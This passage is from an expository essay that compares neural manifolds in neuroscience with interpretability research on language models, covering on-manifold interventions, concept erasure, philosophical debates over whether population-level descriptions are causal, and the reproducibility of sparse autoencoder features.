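| B, first case, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

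The intervention works in both cases, but in the first it works only through u₃, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the added vector reproduces the way the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway, and show that a change of this kind can appear harmless in one context and alter the output in another.

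The example also shows that an average of natural states need not behave like a natural state. The average of the two natural class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three hidden units are zero, so the network does not assign it to class A. The curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B both pass through averages, so researchers have to check by intervention that each model responds to these points as it does to natural states. The changes in output suggest that both models mostly do.

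One remedy is to penalise interventions that push activations outside their natural range. Grant and colleagues added such a penalty to a method that learns which subspace of the activations holds a variable, so that researchers can swap the variable's value between prompts. The penalty pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

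In artificial data, the penalty also helped the learned subspaces work on held-out classes. How far the altered activations strayed during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on these classes. The researchers cannot yet reliably tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and the penalty reduces both.

### Erasing a concept without leaving the natural range

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested a related idea on concept erasure, which means removing one kind of information from a representation while keeping the rest. A company might want to remove information about people's gender but keep information about their profession, which is difficult because the two are often correlated. *MANCE* proposed the manifold constraint hypothesis, which predicts that if two changes remove the target information equally well, the one that stays on the manifold of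 natural representations will do less damage to other information.

Their method first trains a nonlinear probe to predict the target. It then finds the direction **u** in which a small change to the representation would most alter the probe's prediction. An unconstrained method would move along **u**. MANCE looks at the nearest natural representations, finds the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of **u** that lies along those directions:

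**u**′ = BBᵀ**u**

The columns of B are the local directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The method repeatedly takes a step that gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more. Each step is limited to a fraction of the average distance to those neighbours. The method retrains the probe every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can leave subtler ones that a new probe will find.

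Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings. These included three concepts in each of 13 language models, and 40 attributes of face images tested under two limits on acceptable damage to other information. They report that adding MANCE to earlier erasure methods consistently left less information about the target. Versions that begin with simpler linear erasure steps also balanced removing the target and preserving other concepts better than similar updates without the constraint.

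The comparison with matched unconstrained updates changes only whether the update stays near the manifold, so it is good evidence that leaving the natural range damages other information. But the manifold here is the range of all natural representations, not a curve for one variable such as the weekday. The tests also used probes to measure what information remained, so they do not show which information the models use. And the most successful version, MANCE++, starts with linear projections of the whole dataset, and the local constraint does not apply to those projections.

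Neither steering nor erasure shows whether a network computes with a manifold. If the network reads only a few directions, keeping activations in their natural range will still preserve those directions and avoid activating hidden pathways. On-manifold interventions would then work better than unconstrained ones even though the network does not compute with the full manifold.

The toy circuit suggests a more direct test, which is to set a few directions to natural values, hold the rest of the activation fixed and see whether the output changes accordingly. Hindupur and colleagues did something close to this and found that single directions were enough to change Qwen's number comparisons. The case for the weekday and character-count manifolds would be stronger if similar searches found no smaller set of directions that had the same effect.

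## Which level of description have neuroscientists and philosophers taken to be real?

The monkeys in Sadtler's cursor experiment could not easily produce activity outside their usual manifold, but researchers disagree about whether this means the manifold causes anything. Disputes over whether neurons or manifolds are "real" usually mix three questions: what exists in the brain, what causes behaviour, and which description explains behaviour best. For example, someone can consistently hold that manifolds exist and explain behaviour best, but that only neurons cause it.

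### The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views

In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer described two ways of explaining cognition. They named the Sherringtonian view after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing the connections between neurons. Its supporters expect to explain cognition similarly, by working out what particular neurons compute and how they connect. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network of many units can compute collectively. Its supporters treat the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a state space. They explain cognition by the regions of that space that represent things and by how the activity moves through it.

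Both views accept that single neurons and populations matter, but they rank them differently. Suppose a ball breaks a window. Barack and Krakauer call the ball's speed and hardness first-level explainers because they explain the break. The ball's molecules are second-level explainers because their arrangement explains why the ball is hard. Hopfieldians treat the population's behaviour as the first-level explainer of cognition, and neurons and their connections as second-level explainers because they explain that behaviour. Barack and Krakauer favour this view.

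Their main argument is against the view that only single neurons carry meanings. People can use the same wave to say hello or to call for help. If only single neurons carried meanings, the brain would need a separate circuit for each reason to wave, and the number of circuits would grow very quickly. The thought that snow is white raises a similar problem. One neuron could stand for the whole thought, but that is hard to believe. Separate neurons could instead stand for "snow", "white" and the relation between them, but then nothing would represent the thought as a whole.

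This is a good argument against giving each neuron its own meaning, but a weaker one against explaining cognition through connections. Barack and Krakauer accept that a Sherringtonian can use population codes, as long as each neuron has a particular role in the circuit. A Sherringtonian could therefore say that a pattern of activity represents the thought and the connections explain how the pattern arises and what it does.

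They also argue that the Hopfieldian view is more general, because any circuit can be described as moving through a state space, while some systems may have no useful description in terms of single neurons. But a description that applies to every system can still miss what matters in a particular one. The toy circuit in the previous section, for example, also moves through a state space, even though neuron 1 alone produces its output.

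The hardest problem for Hopfieldians is the brain's specialised wiring. Barack and Krakauer point out that the path through state space looks the same whichever neurons researchers sample, and conclude that detailed connections are not first-level explainers. This does not follow, because the connections could still explain the path, just as voters' influence on one another may explain how they vote even though polls of different voters give similar results. Cell types may matter too. In *Liset de la Prida explains how neuron subtypes may control the activity*, Middlebrooks (2026) reports that the neuroscientist has found that specific types of neuron control how manifolds form and function.

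Barack and Krakauer allow that Sherringtonian explanations may suit older structures such as the spinal cord, while Hopfieldian ones may suit more flexible areas. The Transmitter's essay on manifolds goes further and calls the choice between neurons and manifolds a false dichotomy. Its author accepts that the neuron is a fundamental unit of computation, but compares explaining behaviour neuron by neuron to summarising an article by defining each of its words.

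### Manifolds as biological entities

In their review *A neural manifold view of the brain*, Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025) claim that manifolds exist as things in the brain, which goes further than ranking them first in explanations. They call manifolds mathematical descriptions of "a meaningful biological entity", namely the collective states a population can be in, given constraints such as its connections and the animal's behaviour.

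In the podcast interview *The Neural Manifold Manifesto* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Gallego claims that manifolds are as real as chairs and tables and have causal power. His evidence that they exist is that they stay the same when other things change. A monkey that has learned a task shows the same manifold two years later, although the electrodes no longer pick up the same neurons. His group also found similar manifolds across monkeys reaching and grasping, and across mice doing the same.

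Comparing two animals requires a linear transformation to line up their activity, and a flexible enough transformation could make almost any two datasets look alike. Gallego therefore ran a control in which one monkey did two closely related tasks, pushing with its wrist in various directions and moving its wrist in those directions. The monkey's manifolds for the two tasks were less similar than those of two monkeys doing the same task, even though the researchers recorded the same neurons in both tasks. This shows that the transformation did not make everything look alike.

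However, the animals in these comparisons also behaved alike, and their manifolds were more similar when their movements were. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the movements rather than the brain's organisation. Gallego replies that the similarity also appears while monkeys prepare a movement, before they make it. He also cites artificial networks, in which manifolds stopped matching when the networks' connections had different statistics.

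The comparison with chairs answers the common objection that manifolds can't be real because they consist only of the activity of neurons. Chairs consist only of atoms, and Gallego suggests that if people had discovered atoms first, they might have denied that chairs exist. The podcast's host is less sure, because researchers can see a neuron and measure its voltage, but they can see a manifold only by plotting it.

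A manifold also differs from a chair in that a chair is in one place at a time, while a manifold is a set of states, only one of which the population occupies at any moment. It is more like the set of places a train can reach. Which places belong to that set is a matter of fact, and anyone who ignored it would predict the train's movements badly, but the rails, not the set, keep the train on its route. Gallego himself calls the manifold a consequence of constraints such as connections and shared inputs. If he is right, the manifold's stability is good evidence that those constraints exist, but it does not show that the manifold causes anything itself.

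Gallego's main example of causal power comes from Joe Paton's laboratory. Rats heard two tones and reported whether the interval between them was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. Activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, followed the same path through state space each time, and its speed along the path was related to the rats' judgements. Cooling the striatum slowed this movement, and the rats then reported that less time had passed. Warming had the opposite effect.

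This is good evidence that the pace of striatal activity affects how rats judge time. But cooling slows the neurons themselves, so a set of neurons that fire in sequence, each marking a different moment, would produce the same result. The host similarly suggested that a few single neurons might be responsible. Gallego answered that manifolds can be reduced to neurons, but that nobody could predict the collective pattern by looking at neurons one at a time. That is a claim about what researchers can find out, and leaves open whether the manifold causes anything that the neurons don't.

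### Mapping models onto mechanisms

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model of the brain explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces it, and the relations among those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A tide table predicts high water accurately but fails this test, because nothing in it corresponds to the moon's gravity.

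This requirement separates explanation from prediction and would exclude the waves that PCA finds in unrelated random walks, but it seems to exclude too much. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, a conference paper discussed below, objects that a search for separate parts cannot accommodate variables that exist only at the population level. In Mante's experiment, for example, no single part corresponds to the evidence for leftward motion, because so many cortical neurons have mixed selectivity.

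Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, offer a way to keep a version of the requirement. They agree that a manifold is only a descriptive model, and yields no testable predictions, unless it is linked to causal mechanisms. They propose looking for that link in the pattern of connections between neurons.

The fly's internal compass is the best case for Kaplan and Craver's view. Theorists had proposed that head-direction cells maintain a single bump of activity by exciting their neighbours and inhibiting the rest. Separate "rotation cells" would shift the bump as the animal turned. More than twenty years later, researchers mapped the fly's neurons one by one and found these connections. When they created a second bump with light, the original disappeared, as the model predicts. Each part of the model now corresponds to a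 type of cell or connection, as Kaplan and Craver's test requires.

Mice have a similar ring, but nobody has yet found the circuit that produces it. In models, inhibition between rotation cells and head-direction cells can produce almost the same ring without excitation among neighbouring cells. Finding a manifold is therefore not enough to identify the circuit that produces it.

### Latent circuits

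For areas where cells have mixed selectivity, Langdon and colleagues suggest looking for a latent circuit. In this model, introduced earlier as **y** = Q**x**, each of a few nodes is a pattern of activity across many neurons, given by one column of Q. In the simplest, linear case, the nodes' activity **x** changes according to

**ẋ** = A**x**

where A lists the connection strengths between nodes. Because the columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, the neurons' activity **y** also gives that of the nodes, **x** = Qᵀ**y**, so

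**ẏ** = Q**ẋ** = QA**x** = QAQᵀ**y**

The neurons then behave as if J = QAQᵀ were their connection matrix. Suppose there are four neurons and two nodes. Node 1 is the pattern (½, ½, ½, ½), node 2 is (½, −½, ½, −½), and the only connection runs from node 1 to node 2 with strength a. In QAQᵀ, every neuron excites neurons 1 and 3 with strength a/4 and inhibits neurons 2 and 4 equally strongly. The connection between the nodes corresponds to all sixteen connections between neurons together, not to any single one.

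This satisfies a looser form of Kaplan and Craver's requirement, in which a variable corresponds to a pattern of activity and a causal relation to a pattern of connections. Researchers can also predict how changing one connection in the small circuit should alter the large network, and then test that prediction. Langdon and colleagues report that such changes had the predicted effects in artificial networks trained on a cognitive task.

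The same work shows that a clear picture of a manifold can be a poor guide to what a network does. Regression, the kind of method Mante and colleagues used, and the latent-circuit method both found low-dimensional structure in the same activity, but they gave contradictory accounts of how the artificial networks represented irrelevant stimuli. Only the latent-circuit account held up when researchers changed the networks' activity and connections.

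In animals, the link between neurons' connections and population activity is still mostly a proposal. Researchers can increasingly use light to activate chosen patterns of neurons, but they cannot yet change chosen patterns of connections. Langdon and colleagues also caution that brains may not use the simple connection patterns that theorists build into their models.

### Causes as difference-makers

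The philosopher James Woodward defends an account of causation called interventionism, in which X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that does not affect Y by another route. A barometer reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not bring rain, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. The test does not require a cause to be a part of anything, and it applies equally to a molecule, a neuron or a population.

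*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* (2026) applies this account to manifolds. It argues that models like Mante's identify real causes, because they show how the system's output would change if its inputs or its position in state space changed.

One difficulty with treating a population variable as a cause is that an intervention is supposed to hold other causes fixed. A population variable is calculated from the neurons' firing rates, so nobody can change it while keeping every rate the same. If this disqualified it as a cause, temperature could not cause anything either, since a gas's temperature can't change unless the motion of its molecules changes. The paper follows Woodward and others in arguing that an experimenter does not have to hold fixed the things a variable consists of.

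The paper relies partly on proportionality to choose between levels. This is the principle that a cause should be just specific enough to account for the effect. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. The proportional cause is that the card is red. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, and "coloured" is too general, because it would not have pecked at a blue one.

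The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a muscle that responds to the sum of two cells' firing rates. It contracts equally whether the rates are 30 and 10, 20 and 20, or 10 and 30 spikes per second. The cause proportional to the contraction is that the rates add up to 40, because the exact pair of rates is too specific and one cell's rate leaves out the other's contribution. The sum, a population variable, is therefore the better cause to cite here, although it consists of nothing but the two cells' activity.

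Proportionality does not always favour populations, however. In the toy circuit with 100 neurons, an experimenter can raise the average firing rate by one spike per second in several ways:

| Change to the firing rates | Change in the average | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 neurons rise by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 99 copies rise by about 1.01 each | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 rises by 100 and the copies stay still | 1 | 100 |

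The same change in the average can have three different effects, so the average is a poor candidate for a cause. This suggests testing a population variable by changing it in several ways and checking whether the effect is the same each time. The variables in Sadtler's interface pass this test by design, because the cursor's movement depended only on the ten shared patterns, regardless of how individual units combined to produce them. The equivalent test for the rats' sense of time would be to slow the movement of neural activity through state space by some means other than cooling and check whether their judgements shift by the same amount.

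The paper also argues that population variables are stable causes, because the same manifolds appear in different animals and behavioural states. But a manifold could recur without having the same effects on behaviour. Experimenters would have to repeat the interventions in each condition to find out.

### Vehicle realism without separate parts

A related dispute concerns what in the brain carries a representation. Philosophers call the carrier a vehicle, as ink on paper is the vehicle of a written sentence. Vehicle realism is the view that representations have physical vehicles in the brain. Burnston (2020), in *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience*, accepts this view but rejects an assumption that often comes with it, that each thing the brain's algorithm represents has its own separate part of the brain and each step of the algorithm is a causal interaction between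 such parts. He calls this assumption algorithmic homuncularism and attributes it to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, among others.

Burnston's first example is the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area involved in choices. In a common model, some cells represent the available options and their values, while others later compute the value of the chosen option. Hunt and colleagues (2015) tested this model in monkeys that chose between options with different rewards and drawbacks. They recorded single cells and local field potentials, which reflect the summed electrical activity of many cells, and applied PCA to the field potentials.

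The first component tracked the size of the signal, and the second tracked how quickly it changed. On trials with high-value options, the monkeys chose faster and the signal rose faster. Once the analysis accounted for the second component, the value of the chosen option no longer helped to explain the activity of single cells. Burnston concludes that the whole population moves towards a choice, and that chosen value is not a separate stage. On this account, activity correlates with chosen value because the population moves faster on some trials.

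The second PCA component may reflect only timing, since small timing differences can produce a component like it, as the section on artefacts explained. In that case, the PCA result would still undermine the idea of a separate stage for chosen value, but it would not show that the component is a vehicle. The cells' correlations with the values of particular options also remained after the analysis, so a defender of separate parts could propose a different algorithm.

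Rich and Wallis (2016) found that while monkeys chose between two pictures, the neural population switched back and forth between states corresponding to the two pictures' values. It switched more often when the values were close and when the monkeys took longer to decide. This suggests that one population evaluates each option in turn, which does not fit well with a comparison confined to a single stage.

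Burnston proposes to distinguish vehicles by the effects that task variables have on the population's dynamics. In Mante's experiment, motion and colour would have distinct vehicles because they push the population state in different directions, even though the same cells respond to both. One difficulty is that experimenters choose the task variables, and almost any variable that affects the population would push its state in some direction. Burnston also accepts Shea's requirement that a representation must help the system perform a function. This excludes variables that merely leave a trace in the activity, but showing that a variable meets it requires an intervention, not just PCA.

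In *What is a theory of neural representation for?*, Richmond argues that philosophers can explain why such models succeed without first deciding what a representation is. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers describe its gears as representing the sun and moon because astronomy then provides a model of how the gears work together. This description can reveal the device's causal structure whether or not the gears represent the moon in any deeper sense. Someone could treat the head-direction ring the same way, accepting that the cells' coordinated activity is real while leaving open whether the ring is a representation.

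### Chirimuuta on non-causal explanation and idealisation

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta questions whether a good model of the brain has to describe causes. In work published in 2018, she argued that some explanations in computational neuroscience are non-causal. Like causal explanations, they answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, but they do not describe the result of an intervention.

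The head-direction system offers a simple illustration. Why can't a single cell with a smooth tuning curve f(θ) represent every heading? Consider the difference between its rates at opposite headings:

d(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°)

Let d be the difference between a cell's firing rates at one heading and at the opposite heading. Turning the animal through 180° reverses the sign of d, and because d changes smoothly, it must pass through zero during the turn. The cell therefore fires at the same rate for at least one pair of opposite headings, which an observer of that cell alone could not tell apart. If the animal could turn its head through only a quarter of a circle, one cell would be enough to distinguish its headings. This shows how a different range of movement would change the result, but the explanation depends on a mathematical fact that no experimenter can change.

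Explanations of this kind are hard to reconcile with Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because the fact about smooth curves does not correspond to a part of the mechanism. The 2026 conference paper considers whether all manifold models are non-causal in this way and single neurons are the real causes. It argues in response that experimenters can intervene on population variables. This is convincing for position on the ring, which experimenters can change, but less convincing for the fact that the ring needs at least two dimensions. One model may therefore provide both causal and non-causal explanations.

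Chirimuuta is also wary of taking simplified models literally. The host of Brain Inspired raised this concern with Gallego and mentioned the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", the mistake of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. This mistake is easy to make with manifolds, because the analyst supplies the smooth surface and often decides how many dimensions to keep.

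Gallego's comparison with chairs does not fully answer this worry, because people don't need to choose a method of analysis to find a chair. A better answer is to check which features of the manifold remain when the method changes. The loop in head-direction activity appears with several methods and persists during REM sleep, whereas the number of dimensions depends on the measure used. There is therefore a stronger case for treating the loop as a feature of the brain than for treating any particular number of dimensions as one.

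### Where the positions conflict

Humphries calls the two views of dimensionality reduction mentioned earlier the weak and strong principles. Under the weak principle, it is a convenient tool for describing data, and under the strong principle, it is a way of finding out how circuits compute. He suggests that both may apply in the brain, because independent evidence supports the strong principle but some neural phenomena are not addressed by it.

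Gallego clearly holds the strong principle, but one can also hold it without his claim about causal power. Langdon and colleagues think researchers can learn from manifolds how a circuit computes, provided they find the connections responsible. Similarly, one can hold the weak principle while believing that the activity really is low-dimensional and doubting only that this matters to the circuit.

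Some of the conflict between Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians disappears once the question is specific enough. Researchers have changed a fly's course by moving the bump of activity in its compass. The bump's new position is the natural explanation for the change of course, while inhibition between cells explains why there is only one bump. Similarly, in Barack and Krakauer's own example, the ball's molecules are a second-level explanation of the broken window but a first-level explanation of the ball's hardness.

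Experiments can check consequences of the claim that explanations of cognition can leave out detailed connections, so the claim is not only a matter of which question we ask. In one model of the head-direction ring, neighbouring cells maintain the bump by exciting each other and rotation cells only move it, so silencing the rotation cells should leave a bump that no longer follows the animal's turns. In the model that relies on inhibition between the two kinds of cell, silencing the rotation cells should remove the bump. The two circuits have nearly the same manifold, so someone who knew only the manifold could not predict which would happen.

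## Which arguments carry over from brains to artificial networks?

Researchers can read a language model's connections directly, so they don't have to infer them from its manifolds. This is one of several differences from brains that affect which of neuroscience's arguments apply to artificial networks.

### Which precedent applies

Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial networks work, first moved from describing single units to describing directions in activation space, because many units respond to several unrelated things. Some are now moving from directions to curved manifolds. Neuroscientists' move from single neurons to populations supports different conclusions depending on which of these two changes it resembles.

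*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares neuroscience's shift from single neurons to populations with the shift from units to directions in artificial networks. An artificial unit corresponds to a neuron, and a direction is a population-level description because it combines the activity of many units. Mante's motion axis was a direction of this kind. Each coordinate of Georgopoulos's population vector was too, since it is a weighted sum of firing rates. On this comparison, the history of neuroscience supports the search for directions.

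One could instead compare a dictionary feature to a neuron. Researchers label both by looking for what activates them most, and a set of neurons or a set of features can tile a manifold. The same history would then suggest that researchers should study manifolds rather than catalogue features.

The comparison with units fits better, because neuroscientists objected mainly to giving each cell its own meaning. Many of the manifolds they turned to were flat. Sadtler's intrinsic manifold, for example, was a flat 10-dimensional space, spanned by 10 directions.

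The closest precedent for the change from directions to curved manifolds is a later and smaller dispute among neuroscientists who already studied populations. It includes De and Chaudhuri's argument that PCA overestimates dimension and the discovery of the grid-cell torus. These results show that curvature matters in some systems, but not that directions are generally the wrong description.

### Mixed selectivity

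Mixed selectivity undermined the idea that each neuron has one meaning, and the same argument applies to artificial units. Colin and colleagues tested it with 481 people and two networks that classify photographs. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated either one unit or one direction from a learned dictionary, beside nine contrasting images. Participants then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. They were right more often for dictionary directions than for units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. (The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of non-negative patterns, and not from sparse autoencoders.)

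However, mixed units are not evidence against the view that features are directions. In the exclusive-or example, no weighted sum of the two pure units could solve the task, but adding a mixed unit made it solvable with the weighted sum r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃. That sum measures activity along a direction in state space, so the unit's nonlinear mixing created a direction for a variable that had none before.

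By the same reasoning, directions are easier to find and therefore less informative. If the responses to Rigotti's 24 conditions spanned all 23 available dimensions, a linear readout could separate any of more than 16 million groupings, almost all of which would mean nothing to the monkey. Similarly, a linear probe on a layer with 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of 4,097 activations, unless those activations happen to span fewer dimensions. Researchers therefore test probes on examples they did not use for fitting.

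Units can also be mixed for different reasons. Superposition requires sparse features, but the mixing that Rigotti and colleagues described does not. In Mante's experiment, for example, every trial included both motion and colour. Regression could separate two variables that are always present, but a sparse dictionary might not. Mixed units in a language model therefore don't by themselves show that a sparse autoencoder is the right tool.

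Dictionary features can have mixed selectivity too, such as those in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to 1914, 1924 and 1934. This is a weakness of that dictionary, since other directions might separate the decade from the last digit. The shape of some variables is a stronger argument against single directions. A single direction can't distinguish every heading on a circle, even if it responds only to heading, and neither can a single head-direction cell.

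### Stability across days and animals

Advocates of neural manifolds often argue that manifolds persist while the recorded neurons change. *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) tested this in six monkeys that reached for eight targets, over periods of about 20 to 750 days. The electrodes recorded about a hundred neurons at a time in each area, gradually losing some and gaining others.

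For each day, the researchers used PCA to reduce the activity in primary motor cortex to 10 components. They then aligned pairs of days with canonical correlation analysis. If the tables A and B list the 10 components at matching moments on two days, the method finds weights **a** and **b** that maximise the correlation between A**a** and B**b**, then finds further pairs of weights whose weighted sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

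The researchers divided the correlations between days by those between two blocks of trials on the same day, so 1 would mean the days differed no more than the blocks did. In one monkey, alignment raised the average from 0.38 to 0.93. Results for the other implants in motor cortex were similar. A formula fitted to predict hand movement from one day's aligned activity worked almost as well on other days as formulas fitted on those days. The alignment became worse when the researchers distorted the activity nonlinearly, so the method does not make just any two datasets match.

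This does not show that single neurons are unstable. Gallego and colleagues attribute much of the change in their recordings to the electrodes picking up different neurons over time. In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues followed the same neurons for days to weeks while rats performed a practised sequence of lever presses. The neurons' firing patterns were highly stable. An exponential decay fitted to their similarity between days had a median time constant of 29 days in motor cortex and 87 days in the striatum. Slow changes in the rats' behaviour could explain the small drift that remained.

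Jensen and colleagues also simulated networks that produced a fixed output. In some, the units kept the same activity patterns from session to session, while in others the patterns drifted. After alignment, the population activity was stable in both kinds of network. A stable manifold is therefore compatible with either stable or drifting neurons, so Gallego's result does not favour either.

Comparisons between animals support the population view better, because a neuron in one monkey usually has no identifiable counterpart in another. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, aligned population activity from 126 pairs of sessions from three monkeys. The aligned activity was almost as strongly correlated as activity from two sets of trials in one session. Networks trained to predict one monkey's hand movements from its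 aligned activity predicted another monkey's movements almost as well as networks trained on that second monkey. The match was weaker among four mice, whose movements varied more.

Safaie and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent artificial networks to produce nearly the same output with different internal dynamics, so similar behaviour did not guarantee similar activity. They suggest that animals of one species share dynamics because evolution and development give them similar circuits. Artificial networks do not share that history, but two language models with the same architecture and training data might resemble each other for comparable reasons.

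### Retraining sparse autoencoders

Dictionary features seem much less stable than these manifolds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on activations from one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed, the number that determines the random starting values. The researchers counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (an angle of at most about 46°).

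The average feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent. Removing stable features damaged the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often.

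The unstable directions were not random. Together they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of this space in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder finds three directions along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds these:

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

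Each set consists of three perpendicular directions, and the two sets span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so none of the features would count as recurring.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane and recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. The explanation is less certain for GPT-2, because the unstable features there occupied roughly three fifths of the available dimensions by the researchers' measure, and any two spaces that large must overlap considerably.

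Other studies give lower figures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Delisle and Tan also studied ten models, ranking features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. The features that seemed most important by this measure were often the least reproducible. In five models, only 5 to 11 per cent of the top 50 recurred in another run, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features.

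The cause was massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. They can make the first principal component account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder can represent this component in many equally accurate ways. An activation of (10, 0), for instance, is ten times the direction (1, 0), but it is also

6.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 × (0.8, −0.6)

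An autoencoder that limits only the number of active features does not favour the single direction if both versions are within the limit. A penalty on the size of the activations would favour it, because the sizes add up to 10 for the single direction and 12.5 for the other version. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent. Removing the first component before training raised that share to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. However, the share of *all* features that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so massive activations do not explain most of the instability.

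The results for brains and dictionaries are hard to compare directly, because the researchers varied different things:

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One monkey's motor cortex on different days | Which neurons the electrodes picked up | Similarity of 0.93 after alignment, 0.38 before |
| The same neurons in rats over days to weeks | Time | Similarity decayed with a median time constant of 29 days in motor cortex and 87 in striatum |
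| 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 | The random start of the analysis | 75 per cent average recurrence |
| Top 50 features in five language models | The random start of the analysis | 5 to 11 per cent recurrence |

Gallego and colleagues repeated the measurement, while Gerasimov and colleagues repeated only the analysis. GPT-2 and any manifold in its activations stayed the same between runs. An unstable dictionary is therefore evidence against treating its features as parts of the network, but it is not evidence that the network's representations are unstable. To match the comparison between monkeys, researchers would have to train several language models from different seeds and compare their activations.

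Unlike the dictionary comparisons, the neural comparisons also allowed a fitted transformation. Canonical correlation analysis gives the same score after any invertible linear change to either dataset, so it can't distinguish a circle from a long, thin ellipse. The closest counterpart to the neural results is Gerasimov's finding that the unstable features span similar spaces in different runs. Both suggest that a subspace can be more stable than the axes researchers use to describe it, but neither shows that the activity within it is curved.

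A reproducible description can still be wrong. Repeating PCA on the same data gives the same components, except that their signs can flip and components that explain exactly equal variance can differ. Yet the waves it finds in head-direction activity do not match any cell's tuning.

### Cells and dictionary features

A neuron is a cell that exists whether or not anyone records it, so its existence needs no defence, though claims about what it represents do. A dictionary feature is the result of fitting a model to activations, so researchers need to defend both the claim that it exists independently of the fitted model and any claim about what it represents.

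(Neuroscientists' "units" are not always single cells. Gallego and colleagues mostly used the combined activity that each electrode picked up, and a unit in a brain scan contains a very large number of cells.)

This difference affects experiments that remove neurons or features. Silencing a neuron is a definite physical change. Removing a dictionary feature means subtracting its direction, multiplied by its activation, from a reconstruction, and the result depends on which other features the autoencoder learned. In the example above, removing the second feature leaves (5, 3.75), which has a sideways part that the original activation lacked. Delisle and Tan found this effect in four models. Removing only the sideways part of an important feature's contribution caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage that removing the whole feature did. Much of the features' apparent importance therefore came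 from how the dictionary had divided up the first component.

An interpretable label does not show that a feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatically generated descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Stability is the better test here, although neurons count as parts of the brain without any such test.

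### Privileged bases

The axes defined by individual cells matter because each cell applies a nonlinear function to its own input, and hidden units in an artificial network do the same. Suppose two units receive inputs of 1 and −1 and apply ReLU. Their outputs are 1 and 0. If we instead rotate the inputs counterclockwise by 45°, apply ReLU and rotate the result back, we get 1 and −1, so the choice of axes changes what the units compute. Researchers often give this as the reason some single units are interpretable at all, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) offers a formal argument for it.

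The residual stream of a language model is different. A layer reads the stream's activation h through a matrix W_in and adds its output through a matrix W_out. Suppose we rotate the whole stream, replacing h with Rh, W_in with W_inRᵀ and W_out with RW_out. The layer's hidden units then receive

W_inRᵀRh = W_inh

exactly as before, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. If we do the same at every layer and at the model's input and output, its predictions do not change. The normalisation steps depend mainly on the activation's length, which rotation preserves, and we can first move any separate scaling of the axes into the neighbouring weights.

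A trained model may still use some axes of the residual stream in special ways. For example, massive activations are concentrated in a few axes. But the rotation would spread these values over many axes without changing any prediction. Their concentration therefore shows where training put certain signals, but not that the computation depends on those axes.

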